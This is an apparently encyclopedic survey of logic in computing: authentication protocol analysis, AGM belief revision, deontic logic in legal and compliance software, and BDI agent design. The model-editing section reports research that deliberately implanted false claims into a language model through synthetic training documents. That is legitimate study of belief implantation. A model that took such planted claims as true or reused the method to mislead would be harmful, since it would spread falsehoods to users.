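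One protocol that Burrows and colleagues checked was Needham's own, which he and Michael Schroeder had published in 1978. In it, a server creates a key for Alice and Bob and sends Bob's copy through Alice, encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Bob can conclude that the server once sent the message, but nothing in it shows him that it is recent, so the proof can't be completed unless he assumes that it is. An intruder who has obtained an old key can therefore resend the old message that contained it, and Bob will accept it. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco had already found this attack in 1981, but using the logic reveals the missing assumption as a matter of routine. Burrows and colleagues also found a similar flaw in a draft of X.509, an international standard.

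It was less clear what a proof in the logic established. In 1990 Dan Nessett constructed a protocol that reveals the secret key to everyone and showed that it passed the logic's analysis. Burrows and colleagues replied that their logic concerned authentication, not secrecy, and that Nessett had started from an absurd assumption. In *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, Abadi and Tuttle conceded that the logic had "created some confusion" and offered a new account of what its formulas mean.

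Another protocol from the same 1978 paper, a public-key one, was a more damaging case. Alice sends Bob a random number that only he can decrypt. He returns it with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice, and she sends his number back. Each seems to have proved their identity by reading something nobody else could. The 1989 analysis found no way for an intruder to impersonate Alice. Lowe found one with a model checker in the mid-1990s, reported in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*.

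1. Alice opens a session with Mallory, a registered user who happens to be dishonest, and sends him her number.
2. Mallory encrypts her number for Bob and opens a session with him in Alice's name.
3. Bob returns Alice's number and his own, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this, but he forwards it to her.
4. Alice takes it for Mallory's reply and sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Mallory.
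5. Mallory now has Bob's number. He sends it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

No one has broken any encryption. Analysts usually assume that the encryption is perfect because they are looking for attacks that bypass it (Paulson 2022, *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*). The repair is a small change: Bob includes his name in his reply, so Alice notices at step 4 that it didn't come from Mallory. Lowe used the model checker to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system, then proved that this result implied security in a system of any size.

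The earlier analysis missed the attack because the logic describes the beliefs of "trustworthy parties". It cannot represent a registered user who cheats, or what he can do by mixing two sessions. Lowe used a model checker, which tries such combinations. His program was a general one, whereas most earlier automated analysis had relied on special-purpose tools, according to Meadows in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*. Researchers have since built more powerful tools, such as ProVerif and Tamarin, and used them to analyze drafts of TLS 1.3, which protects much of the traffic on the web. These tools apply rules for decrypting and combining messages to determine what an attacker could learn, and make no use of the parties' beliefs.

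For a few years, protocol designers used the 1989 logic as a tool, following its fixed procedure. Better tools then replaced it for serious work, though designers still sometimes include a proof in it when they present a new protocol. The logic owes little to philosophy, since the original version treats a party's beliefs as just a set of formulas that the rules generate and doesn't use Hintikka's possible situations.

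### Which beliefs to give up

Neither Hintikka's logic nor the authentication logic covers what to do when new information contradicts old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces the standard theory of that problem to two sources, one of which is law. Suppose one provision of a legal code classifies restaurants as shops, and another requires shops to close on Sundays. Together they require restaurants to close on Sundays. If the legislature wants to repeal that duty, it could strike out either provision, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson studied this problem around 1980.

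The other source is the conditional sentence. Ramsey had suggested that people judge "if $p$, then $q$" by adding $p$ hypothetically to what they believe and asking whether $q$ follows. If they already believe that $p$ is false, they have to remove something first. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors wanted to know what. He joined forces with the other two, and in 1985 they published the theory now known by their initials, AGM. Its main postulates for revising a set of beliefs by new information $p$ are these:

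- Success: the new beliefs include $p$.
- Consistency: the new beliefs don't contradict one another, unless $p$ contradicts itself.
- Vacuity: if $p$ is compatible with the old beliefs, keep all of them and just add $p$.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent information leads to the same result.
- Closure: the new beliefs include everything that follows from them.

In a small example of belief revision, Irene believes that Ana is in the office, that Ana's car is in the car park whenever Ana is in the office, and that the office closes at six. Irene then looks out of the window and sees that the car isn't in the car park.

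1. She finds the largest parts of her list that don't imply that the car is there. There are two. One keeps Ana's presence and the closing time, and the other keeps the rule about the car and the closing time.
2. She chooses between them. If she is surer of the rule, she gives up the belief that Ana is in the office. If she has no preference, she keeps only what both parts share, the closing time.
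3. She adds the new fact. If she kept the rule, it now follows that Ana isn't in the office.

If Irene had been surer that Ana was in, she would have concluded that Ana had come without her car. The postulates allow all of these outcomes, so the conclusion depends on how firmly Irene holds each belief, which she has to specify herself.

AGM's own version is harder to use because it starts from everything that follows from a person's beliefs rather than from a short list. Since Irene believes that the car is there, she also believes "if the office closes at six, the car is there". If she then learned that the car was not there but kept that sentence, she would have to change her mind about the closing time. Later theorists, above all Sven Ove Hansson, therefore worked with belief bases, which are finite lists like hers.

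Gärdenfors's original project fared badly. In 1986 he proved that Ramsey's test for conditionals conflicts with the postulates in every nontrivial system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the five conditions that can't all hold.

### AGM's record in software

Programmers built systems that revised beliefs before there was a theory of how to do it. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stored the reasons for each belief. When a reason disappeared, the program checked whether others remained before dropping the belief. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) compares such systems with the later AGM theory of belief revision. The early programs ran but lacked general principles, which AGM supplied. However, exact revision is intractable in the worst case, and the theory offers little guidance on data structures or on where to get the preferences that determine which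 beliefs to give up. Four decades after AGM, Almeida and Casals still describe revision in real-world agents as the next step.

Database theorists took up AGM in the late 1980s and found that new information can call for two kinds of change. Suppose a database records that exactly one of two lamps is on. If someone reports that the left lamp is on, the right one must be off. But if someone switches the left lamp on, the right one may be on as well. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon called the first kind of change revision and the second update, and gave update its own postulates. Commercial databases mostly avoid the question by rejecting a change that breaks a constraint or by following a fixed instruction, such as deleting every record that depends on the one removed.

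The theory has been more useful for ontologies, which are machine-readable collections of definitions, for example of medical terms. When an ontology implies something false, its maintainers must decide which of its statements to remove, much as a legislature decides which provision to strike out. Almeida and Casals cite work that adapts AGM's operation for removing a belief to this kind of repair. The operation had to be adapted because in some ontology languages no operation satisfies all the original postulates for removal, as Giorgos Flouris and colleagues showed in the mid-2000s.

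Researchers in one field use the AGM postulates as a checklist for comparing methods, but elsewhere AGM is little more than a formal theory. Although AGM clearly came from philosophy, a programmer came up with the most practical idea in the area, which was to keep a record of reasons.

### Editing what a language model says

AGM has recently drawn interest from researchers who edit language models. A language model's training fixes many of its answers, and some of them go out of date. Model editing changes the network's weights so that, say, "Beyoncé's latest album is" gets a new continuation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three traditional tests of an edit: reliability on the edited prompt, generalisation to paraphrases, and locality, meaning that unrelated answers stay the same. Reliability resembles AGM's success postulate, and locality resembles its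 preference for small changes. Closure is harder to test, because someone has to decide what follows from the new fact.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing has taken on the unsolved philosophical problem of how to revise beliefs without recognizing how hard it is. For example, if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. Benchmarks contain edits such as "The Space Needle is in London" with no source or context, so no one can say what a reasonable response would be. Hase and colleagues also doubt that language models always have beliefs to edit.

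To get a definite standard, they trained a small language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from a database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, they could compare the language model's probabilities with those the evidence justified. The edited answer changed, but the probabilities of related facts diverged from the Bayesian ones. AGM allows only belief or its absence, so they used degrees of belief, and their test owes more to Ramsey's tradition than to AGM. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, also used a Bayesian standard, and found that larger and more capable models came closer to it when given evidence in the prompt.

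How well a model adopts a new fact depends heavily on how the fact is introduced. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter model, including one that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and had another model argue against the claim. Direct edits to the weights generalised poorly. Instructions in the prompt worked until the claim was challenged. After training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, the model often stuck to it in both tests, except when the claim was absurd. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, a combination that AGM's consistency postulate rules out.

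Doyle's problem also arises in language models. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score, and then withdrew the priority. When the same candidate also had the highest score, the models should have kept their answer, but they did so only 46.7% of the time. When the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1% of the time. Letting the models reason briefly first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to check the remaining evidence helped only a little, while training on similar examples helped a lot with that kind of task and much less with others. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

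None of this work applies AGM revision to a network's weights, and it is unclear what that would involve, since the weights contain no list of sentences to choose from. Text outside the model does contain such a list. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) describes a system that maintains documents by proposing changes to individual claims before it changes the wording. The system draws on belief bases and on Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction between revision and update. It treats corrections to English Wikipedia from other language editions as revision, and changes to a report when its sources change as update.

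## Deontic logic in law and software, since 1951

Logicians were already trying to formalise obligation before legal codes gave belief revision one of its founding problems. In 1951 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright pointed out that obligation, permission and prohibition are related in the same way as necessity, possibility and impossibility. Something is possible if its opposite isn't necessary, and an act is permitted if refraining from it isn't obligatory. His paper, "Deontic Logic", gave the field its name.

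Other logicians adapted his idea into standard deontic logic, which McNamara and Prakken describe in detail in their *Introduction* to a 1999 collection. In this system, $Op$ means "it ought to be that $p$", and $Pp$, short for $\neg O\neg p$, means "it is permissible that $p$". The system adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary logic.

- $O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (Op \rightarrow Oq)$: if "$p$ only if $q$" ought to be true, and $p$ ought to be true, then $q$ ought to be true.
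- $Op \rightarrow Pp$: whatever is obligatory is permissible, so a thing and its opposite can't both be obligatory.
- If logic alone proves $p$, then $Op$.

Von Wright rejected the rule because it makes trivial truths such as "the door is open or it isn't" obligatory. In possible-worlds semantics, $Op$ is true if $p$ holds in every ideal world, meaning every world where the norms are met.

According to *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013), logicians no longer treat standard deontic logic as a standard. They gave it up largely because it can't represent what people ought to do after they have broken a rule.

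### The letter and the neighbours

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross had found a simpler difficulty in 1941, before the system existed. If a man ought to post a letter, he ought to post it or burn it, because posting it implies "posting or burning". He could apparently meet the second obligation by burning the letter. Pigozzi and van der Torre note in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (2017) that logicians typically blame the puzzle on the way "or" works in ordinary language. The puzzle does little practical harm, because a man who burns the letter still breaks his original obligation.

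The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a much more serious problem in 1963. The first four lines below are the sentences in his example, and a contradiction is derived from them in the other three.

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours: $Og$.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: $O(g \rightarrow t)$.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$.
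4. He doesn't go: $\neg g$.
5. By the first axiom, lines 1 and 2 give $Ot$. He ought to tell them.
6. Lines 3 and 4 give $O\neg t$. He ought not to tell them.
7. By the second axiom, line 5 gives $\neg O\neg t$, which contradicts line 6.

The four sentences describe an ordinary situation, but in this logic they imply a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that used this logic could derive that the man ought to do everything.

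Translating the sentences differently removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 2 becomes $g \rightarrow Ot$, it follows from line 4 alone, because in this logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If line 3 becomes $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, it follows from line 1 alone. He goes in every ideal world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true in all of them, as is any other statement of the form "if he doesn't go, then...".

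No simple translation works because the man goes and tells his neighbours in all the ideal worlds, so those worlds can't show what he should do if he stays at home. Logicians use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that applies when someone has violated another duty. Law and administration contain many of these, such as late fees, penalty clauses and duties to repair damage. Herrestad (1996), in *Is modal logic necessary or to be desired for expert systems in law*, gives the example of a librarian who should put a green note in each book to warn of a four-week limit. If a borrower is over her allowance, the librarian should instead use a red note with a two-week limit. No plausible representation of these instructions in standard deontic logic stays consistent once a borrower exceeds her allowance.

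One proposed repair lets obligations change over time. The man ought to tell his neighbours until it is settled that he won't go, and after that he ought not to. This works well when a punishment follows a crime, but not for an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot in which there ought to be no dog, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. The dog and the sign are there at the same time, so the two obligations can't be assigned to different times.

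Another repair makes obligation conditional from the start. $O(t/g)$ means "he ought to tell them, given that he goes". In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking worlds from better to worse, so that $O(t/g)$ is true if he tells them in the best worlds where he goes. Going and telling them can then be best, while staying home without telling them he's coming is better than staying home after telling them. This makes all four sentences consistent. But "he ought not to tell them, given that he doesn't go" and "he doesn't go" no longer imply that he ought not to tell them, which is the conclusion someone needs when asking a program what to do now.

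Hansson's ranking did prove useful elsewhere. As McNamara and Prakken mention, it anticipated the possible-worlds semantics that researchers later gave to rules with exceptions, such as "birds normally fly".

### Two repairs for computers

Computer scientists had been studying rules with exceptions under the name of non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. One version, defeasible logic, was designed to run in the programming language Prolog. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes its three kinds of rule. Strict rules always hold, defeasible rules hold unless another rule rebuts them, and defeaters can only block conclusions. The Italian computer scientist Guido Governatori and others extended the logic to obligations. The philosopher Donald Nute had applied the same idea to Chisholm's example in 1997, arguing that one may infer a further duty from an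 unfulfilled duty only until there is evidence of a violation. As rules, the example looks like this:

- Going: normally, the man ought to go.
- Telling: if he ought to go, then normally he ought to tell his neighbours.
- Silence: if he doesn't go, then normally he ought not to tell them. This rule overrides the telling rule.

Before anyone knows whether he will go, a program concludes that he ought to go and ought to tell them. When it receives the fact that he isn't going, the silence rule applies and defeats the telling rule, so the program now concludes that he ought not to tell them. No rule conflicts with the going rule, so the program also keeps the obligation to go, which the man has violated. If neither the silence rule nor the telling rule had priority, they would block each other and the program would reach no conclusion about telling.

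Input/output logic, which David Makinson and the Dutch computer scientist Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats norms differently. Many philosophers think that norms, like commands, are neither true nor false. In input/output logic a norm is just a pair $(a, x)$, meaning that in situation $a$, $x$ ought to be the case. If $N$ is the set of norms, $A$ is a description of the situation and $Cn$ adds everything that follows logically, then the simplest version gives these obligations:

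$$out_1(N,A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))$$

The method is to work out what follows from the facts, collect the obligations that the norms attach to those conclusions, and then work out what follows from those obligations. Another version treats the obligations as if they were facts and repeats the process.

Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, works through Chisholm's example with the second version. The norms are $(\top, h)$, $(h, t)$ and $(\neg h, \neg t)$, where $h$ means the man helps, $t$ means he tells, and $\top$ is a statement that is always true. The input is $\neg h$.

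1. The norm $(\top, h)$ always applies, so it produces $h$. Feeding that back in produces $t$.
2. The input $\neg h$ produces $\neg t$, so the output contradicts itself.
3. To avoid this, the logic adds a constraint that the output must be consistent with the facts. Any set of norms that includes $(\top, h)$ fails, because it requires help that the man isn't giving.
4. The largest set that passes is $(h, t)$ and $(\neg h, \neg t)$. Its output is $\neg t$, so he ought not to tell them.

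The technique of dropping just enough norms to restore consistency comes from belief revision. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces the requirement that obligations be consistent with the input to Hansson's view that the input is settled, meaning that it has already happened and nobody can undo it.

Both repairs give the same result about telling. The defeasible version also keeps the obligation to help and records that the man broke it, while constrained input/output logic leaves that obligation out of the result. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what to do next, but for a court, or anyone calculating a penalty, the broken obligation is the most important part.

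Computers can reason with both defeasible logic and constrained input/output logic, but the two differ in how much computation they need. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can draw all the conclusions of basic defeasible logic in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Checking whether something is obligatory under constrained input/output logic is harder than 3-SAT, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Steen's program, *rio*, turns the problem into a series of satisfiability problems and passes them to a solver, the kind of software that handles 3-SAT in practice. *Rio* then produces a finite list from which all the obligations in a situation follow. Steen knew of no earlier software for the constrained version and describes *rio* as a prototype. One obvious application is DAPRECO, a database that encodes much of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in a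 richer form of input/output logic.

Researchers still publish solutions to Chisholm's paradox. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints that other conditions can pre-empt, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires derived obligations to be consistent with the facts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes the paradoxes as "sanity checks" for existing systems. They do work as checks, and a programmer can now choose from many consistent systems. But people disagree about which conclusions are right, so no system has become standard. Herrestad reports that by 1996 this was known as "the Scandal of Deontic Logic".

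### A nationality law without obligations

The best-known attempt to turn a law into a program didn't use deontic logic at all. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules in two months, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain how the rules ran in Prolog. One of them says, roughly:

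- $x$ is a British citizen if $x$ was born in the UK after the act took effect, and a parent of $x$ was then a British citizen or settled in the UK.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. It looks for rules that establish each condition and prompts the user for anything it can't work out, such as Peter's date of birth. Afterwards it can display the rules it used. If a condition is vague, such as being "of good character", the simplest approach is to give the qualified answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

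The act states that such a person "shall be a British citizen". Here "shall" defines a status and doesn't require anyone to do anything. Sergot and colleagues point out that much statutory law consists of definitions like this. They chose this act partly because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and still free of case law. They left out some parts, including the offences. They didn't intend to build a working service. A version with about 150 of the roughly 500 rules ran on a small computer.

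The program that encoded the British Nationality Act 1981 needed a form of non-monotonic reasoning to handle exceptions, although it had no use for an obligation operator. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents are later found and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The act makes no provision for this case, and its drafters seem not to have thought of it.

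Herrestad was puzzled that leading researchers on legal expert systems thought deontic logic desirable or even necessary, yet none of the systems made serious use of it. One of those researchers, Richard Susskind, had co-developed a system for advising on damage claims that contained no deontic logic. McNamara and Prakken likewise found very few applications to legal knowledge in the late 1990s, and those were still largely theoretical. They suggest this was because many legal concepts, such as "vehicle" and "nationality", aren't about obligation, and because modal logicians had done little work on computation.

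Trevor Bench-Capon, a British researcher on AI and law, gave another explanation. Officials use such systems to check whether someone meets certain conditions. The officials themselves aren't supposed to consider breaking the rules, so the software doesn't need to represent what happens if they break them.

Andrew Jones and Sergot himself made the best argument for the other side in 1992. In an extended version, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), they argue that some form of deontic logic is needed whenever one has to distinguish explicitly between what ought to be the case and what is. Their example is the library regulations at Imperial College. A library computer can refuse to register a loan over the limit, so that nobody can violate the limit. But a librarian may have a good reason to lend one more book. Software that allows this has to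 represent both the broken rule and what should happen next, which is Chisholm's problem.

Jones and Sergot are right about when the problem arises, but a program doesn't necessarily need a modal operator to handle it. For example, a library database can mark a loan as "over limit" and attach a shorter deadline. Herrestad compares modal logic to wings, which are only one way to fly. An explicit logic becomes more attractive when duties depend on other duties in long chains, because listing every case by hand becomes hard.

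Standard deontic logic may have a use where nobody needs to represent violations. The Swedish philosophers Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl used it to list every consistent combination of duties and permissions. A single state of affairs has three possibilities, since it can be obligatory, its opposite can be obligatory, or both can be permissible. There are seven if the list also considers whether a particular person brings the state of affairs about. With two people there are 35, or 127 if they can also act jointly. Jones and Sergot proposed using such lists to specify who may do what with a computer file. The American lawyer Layman Allen wanted legislators to use similar techniques to remove ambiguity from statutes, but an attempt in Tennessee to do this routinely by hand failed. Herrestad doubts that drafters always want clarity, since an ambiguous clause can make it easier to agree on a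 controversial law.

### Checking whether a business complies

Companies have a more obvious need to reason about violations, because their procedures have to satisfy regulations that specify what to do when something goes wrong. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) describes a checker called Regorous, which takes a diagram of a procedure and a formal version of the rules as input.

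1. It lists the possible ways the procedure can run. If task A leads either to C or to B followed by D and E in any order, there are three: A-C, A-B-D-E and A-B-E-D.
2. It works out what is true after each task, using notes that an analyst has attached to the diagram.
3. It works out which obligations are in force at each point, and compares them with what is true.

Whether a procedure complies with a rule depends on the type of obligation. Under Australia's 2012 telecoms code, a supplier must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days, so one acknowledgement in that period is enough. The supplier must also refrain from debt collection over a disputed amount while the complaint is open, and a single lapse breaks that obligation. A supplier that misses the two-day deadline has broken the rule but must still acknowledge the complaint. A procedure that breaks a rule can still be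 compliant if it meets every obligation that compensates for the breach. Governatori worked out these distinctions, which have little to do with ideal worlds, by asking how long an obligation stays in force and what happens to it after a violation, and illustrated them with clauses from real laws and contracts.

The obvious alternative is temporal logic, which already had excellent tools. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, another paper from 2014, Governatori argues that it can misrepresent the law. The argument uses an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

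- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Someone who collects it illegally can make up for this by destroying it before looking at it.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so it has broken the rule about medical information and has no way to make up for that.

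In temporal logic, a natural translation of "collecting is forbidden" is "always, no collecting". Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "collecting is permitted" becomes "eventually, collecting". The company did collect personal information, so the formula for permission is true, and the ban on medical information no longer applies. Even with a special operator for compensation, every formula is true and the company passes the check.

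The example shows that this translation confuses what someone did with what they were allowed to do. Temporal logic can still produce the right verdict: if an engineer wrote "never collect medical information without a court order", a model checker would catch the company. But the engineer would first have to combine the three sections and do the legal reasoning. The advantage of deontic logic is that the formal version can follow the act clause by clause, which also makes it easier to update when one clause changes. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) uses defeasible deontic logic rather than temporal logic for similar reasons.

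Most researchers chose the established tools anyway. For *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, López and Hildebrandt (2024) searched for work published up to September 2017, found 5,018 publications and studied 46 closely. Model checking was the usual technique. Most of the 46 offered concepts and prototypes, didn't involve users such as compliance lawyers, and had no way to handle changes in the law. Few had been tried repeatedly in realistic settings. Regorous was further along than most. Governatori's team tested it on an industry partner's complaint procedures under the telecoms code, and it found breaches the company's analysts had missed.

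López and Hildebrandt report that a tool from their own research project, DCR, is now widely used in Danish government. An official draws the activities in a case and connects them with arrows, for instance to show that one activity requires another to follow. Such an arrow amounts to an obligation, but the notation grew out of the theory of concurrent programs, not von Wright's logic.

Researchers have used different logics to encode traffic rules for automated vehicles. In 2020 a group in Munich translated German motorway rules into temporal logic, while Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and others encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Temporal logic suits rules that a car can always obey, such as keeping a safe distance. But many traffic rules have exceptions. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, and a system that assesses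 driving must then determine which rule takes priority.

### Standards that use the vocabulary

The terms of deontic logic have spread further than its rules of inference. LegalRuleML, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2021, is a format for marking up legal texts so that software can process them. It has tags for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, for rules that override others, and for lists of duties in which each later duty applies if the one before it is violated. Governatori helped to write the standard, and these lists closely resemble his treatment of compensation. A separate program has to draw conclusions from the marked-up text, and people can connect the format to different logics. Steen has worked on a framework that passes LegalRuleML documents to automated theorem provers.

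The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a web standard for licences and data-sharing agreements that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2018. A policy might permit a school to print ten copies of an article, prohibit it from selling them, and require it to pay a fee. It can also include a contrary-to-duty obligation, which specifies what the school must do if it sells copies anyway. Whoever writes the policy can choose whether a conflict between a permission and a prohibition is resolved in favour of the permission, in favour of the prohibition, or by voiding the whole policy. News agencies and data-sharing networks use ODRL or formats based on it. However, the 2018 standard explains its terms in ordinary prose and contains no deontic logic, so two programs can interpret the same policy differently. A W3C group has since been working on a formal semantics.

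The programming language Catala, by contrast, uses a logic but no deontic vocabulary. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented it in 2021 for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes and benefits. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, writing the code for each article next to its text. When Merigoux and his colleagues translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

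Catala is built around general rules and exceptions, because statutes often state a rule in one article and limit it in another. For instance, a benefit might be €100 a month by default and €150 for a single parent. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports an error instead of choosing one. This structure comes from default logic, which Raymond Reiter developed for artificial intelligence in 1980. Steen notes that default logic is closely related to constrained input/output logic, so Catala shares part of its method with one of the repairs for Chisholm's paradox. Its designers needed that method to handle exceptions, as Sergot and colleagues had with the abandoned newborn, and could leave obligation out, so Catala has no operator for "ought".

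## A theory of intention and the design of software agents, since 1987

Designers of software agents, which are programs that keep pursuing goals while their surroundings change, took much more from philosophy than designers of legal software, who mostly did without an operator for "ought". Since the late 1980s, many software agents have stored beliefs, desires and intentions separately. The reason for giving intentions their own store comes from the American philosopher Michael Bratman.

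Many philosophers had treated intention as a mixture of desire and belief. On that view, someone who intends to go to a dinner wants to go more than she wants any alternative, and believes that she will. Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions do something that beliefs and desires don't.

Suppose Ann would like to go to a dinner and a concert, both at eight on Friday. She can reasonably want to do both, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she decides on the dinner, her plan for Friday is settled and she can start thinking about how to get there. If someone invites her to a film at the same time, she can decline without weighing it up. She also won't reconsider every time her wish to hear music gets a little stronger.

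An agent with unlimited time to think wouldn't need plans, because it could recalculate the expected utility of every option at every moment. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, pointed out that real agents take time to calculate, and the world may change before they finish, making the answer obsolete. David Israel and Martha Pollack worked on AI at SRI International, a Californian research institute, and together with Bratman they turned his theory into a design for a robot's reasoning.

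### The filter and the override

In their design, plans are usually partial. An agent might decide to buy a book this afternoon and leave open how to pay for it. The design handles new options in four steps.

1. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the partial plans, such as paying in cash or by card. An opportunity analyser proposes options when something in the environment changes.
2. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with existing plans. If the agent already plans to spend all its cash on lunch, paying in cash is out.
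3. An override mechanism checks the same options against a list of conditions that the designer has chosen, for example that an option would save a lot of money. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the agent reconsiders the plan it conflicts with.
4. A deliberation process weighs whatever is left, and the winner becomes a new intention.

The filter only helps if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and his co-authors suggested checking only for clashes of time and place, which a tractable algorithm can do, and accepting that the filter will sometimes let through a bad option or block a good one.

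The override is hard to set. Bratman and colleagues imagined a robot called Rosie that has come to replace the tube in a faulty video display. If she finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, she should obviously reconsider. If she finds that the old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it, she may spend so long comparing the two options that she would have done better to fit the new tube and move on. They called an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't. Making Rosie less cautious saves time on cases like the repairable tube but increases the risk that she will throw away a working display because of its contrast setting, and no setting of the override avoids both mistakes every time.

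### Two logics of intention

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). Their basic notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that $p$ if it wants $p$ to become true, believes that $p$ isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ has come true or that it never will. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for it disappears.

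An agent then intends to do something if it has a persistent goal of having done it right after believing that it was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out accidents. In a story by Chisholm, a man who plans to kill his uncle is so agitated while driving that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. He has killed his uncle, but he didn't believe that he was about to do it, so his intention remains unfulfilled.

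This definition is reductive, because it builds intention out of beliefs and goals that persist. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, sided with Bratman. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they gave intention its own modal operator alongside belief and goal (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Each possible world in their system is a branching tree of futures, described in a logic that computer scientists had developed for checking programs. Rao and Georgeff then defined several kinds of commitment.

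| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Write $I\,p$ for "the agent intends that $p$ will come about", $B\,p$ for "it believes that $p$", and $\Diamond p$ for "$p$ comes about in some future". Leaving out some detail, single-minded commitment is

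$$I\,p \rightarrow \big(I\,p\;\,U\,\,(B\,p \lor \neg B\,\Diamond p)\big)$$

where $U$ is the "until" of temporal logic.

Both logics had to deal with side effects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled, and is sure it will hurt, doesn't intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque answer that pain isn't a persistent goal of hers, since she would drop it if she stopped believing that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff allow her intentions to include worlds in which the filling is painless, although she believes there are no such worlds. Their approach gives the right result, but is hard to see as a description of what goes on when someone visits a dentist.

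Both logics also have odd consequences. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) summarises objections by the computer scientist Munindar Singh to Cohen and Levesque's logic. An agent that has just done something, such as hitting a nail with a hammer, can't intend to do it again straight away, because it believes that it has already done it. One of their theorems also implies, under certain conditions, that an agent's goals will come about even if it doesn't try to achieve them. Rao and Georgeff's logic has a similar problem. They assume that no intention lasts forever, and a blindly committed agent can give one up only by believing that it has succeeded. So if it intends to find a ring that has melted, it must eventually believe that it has found the ring. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that theorems of this kind hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

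### One cycle of a belief-desire-intention program

The running programs are much simpler than either logic. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a loop that the program repeats. Here is one cycle for an imaginary robot that delivers parcels in an office building. Its beliefs are that its battery is full and the lift is working, and someone has just asked it to take a parcel to room 12.

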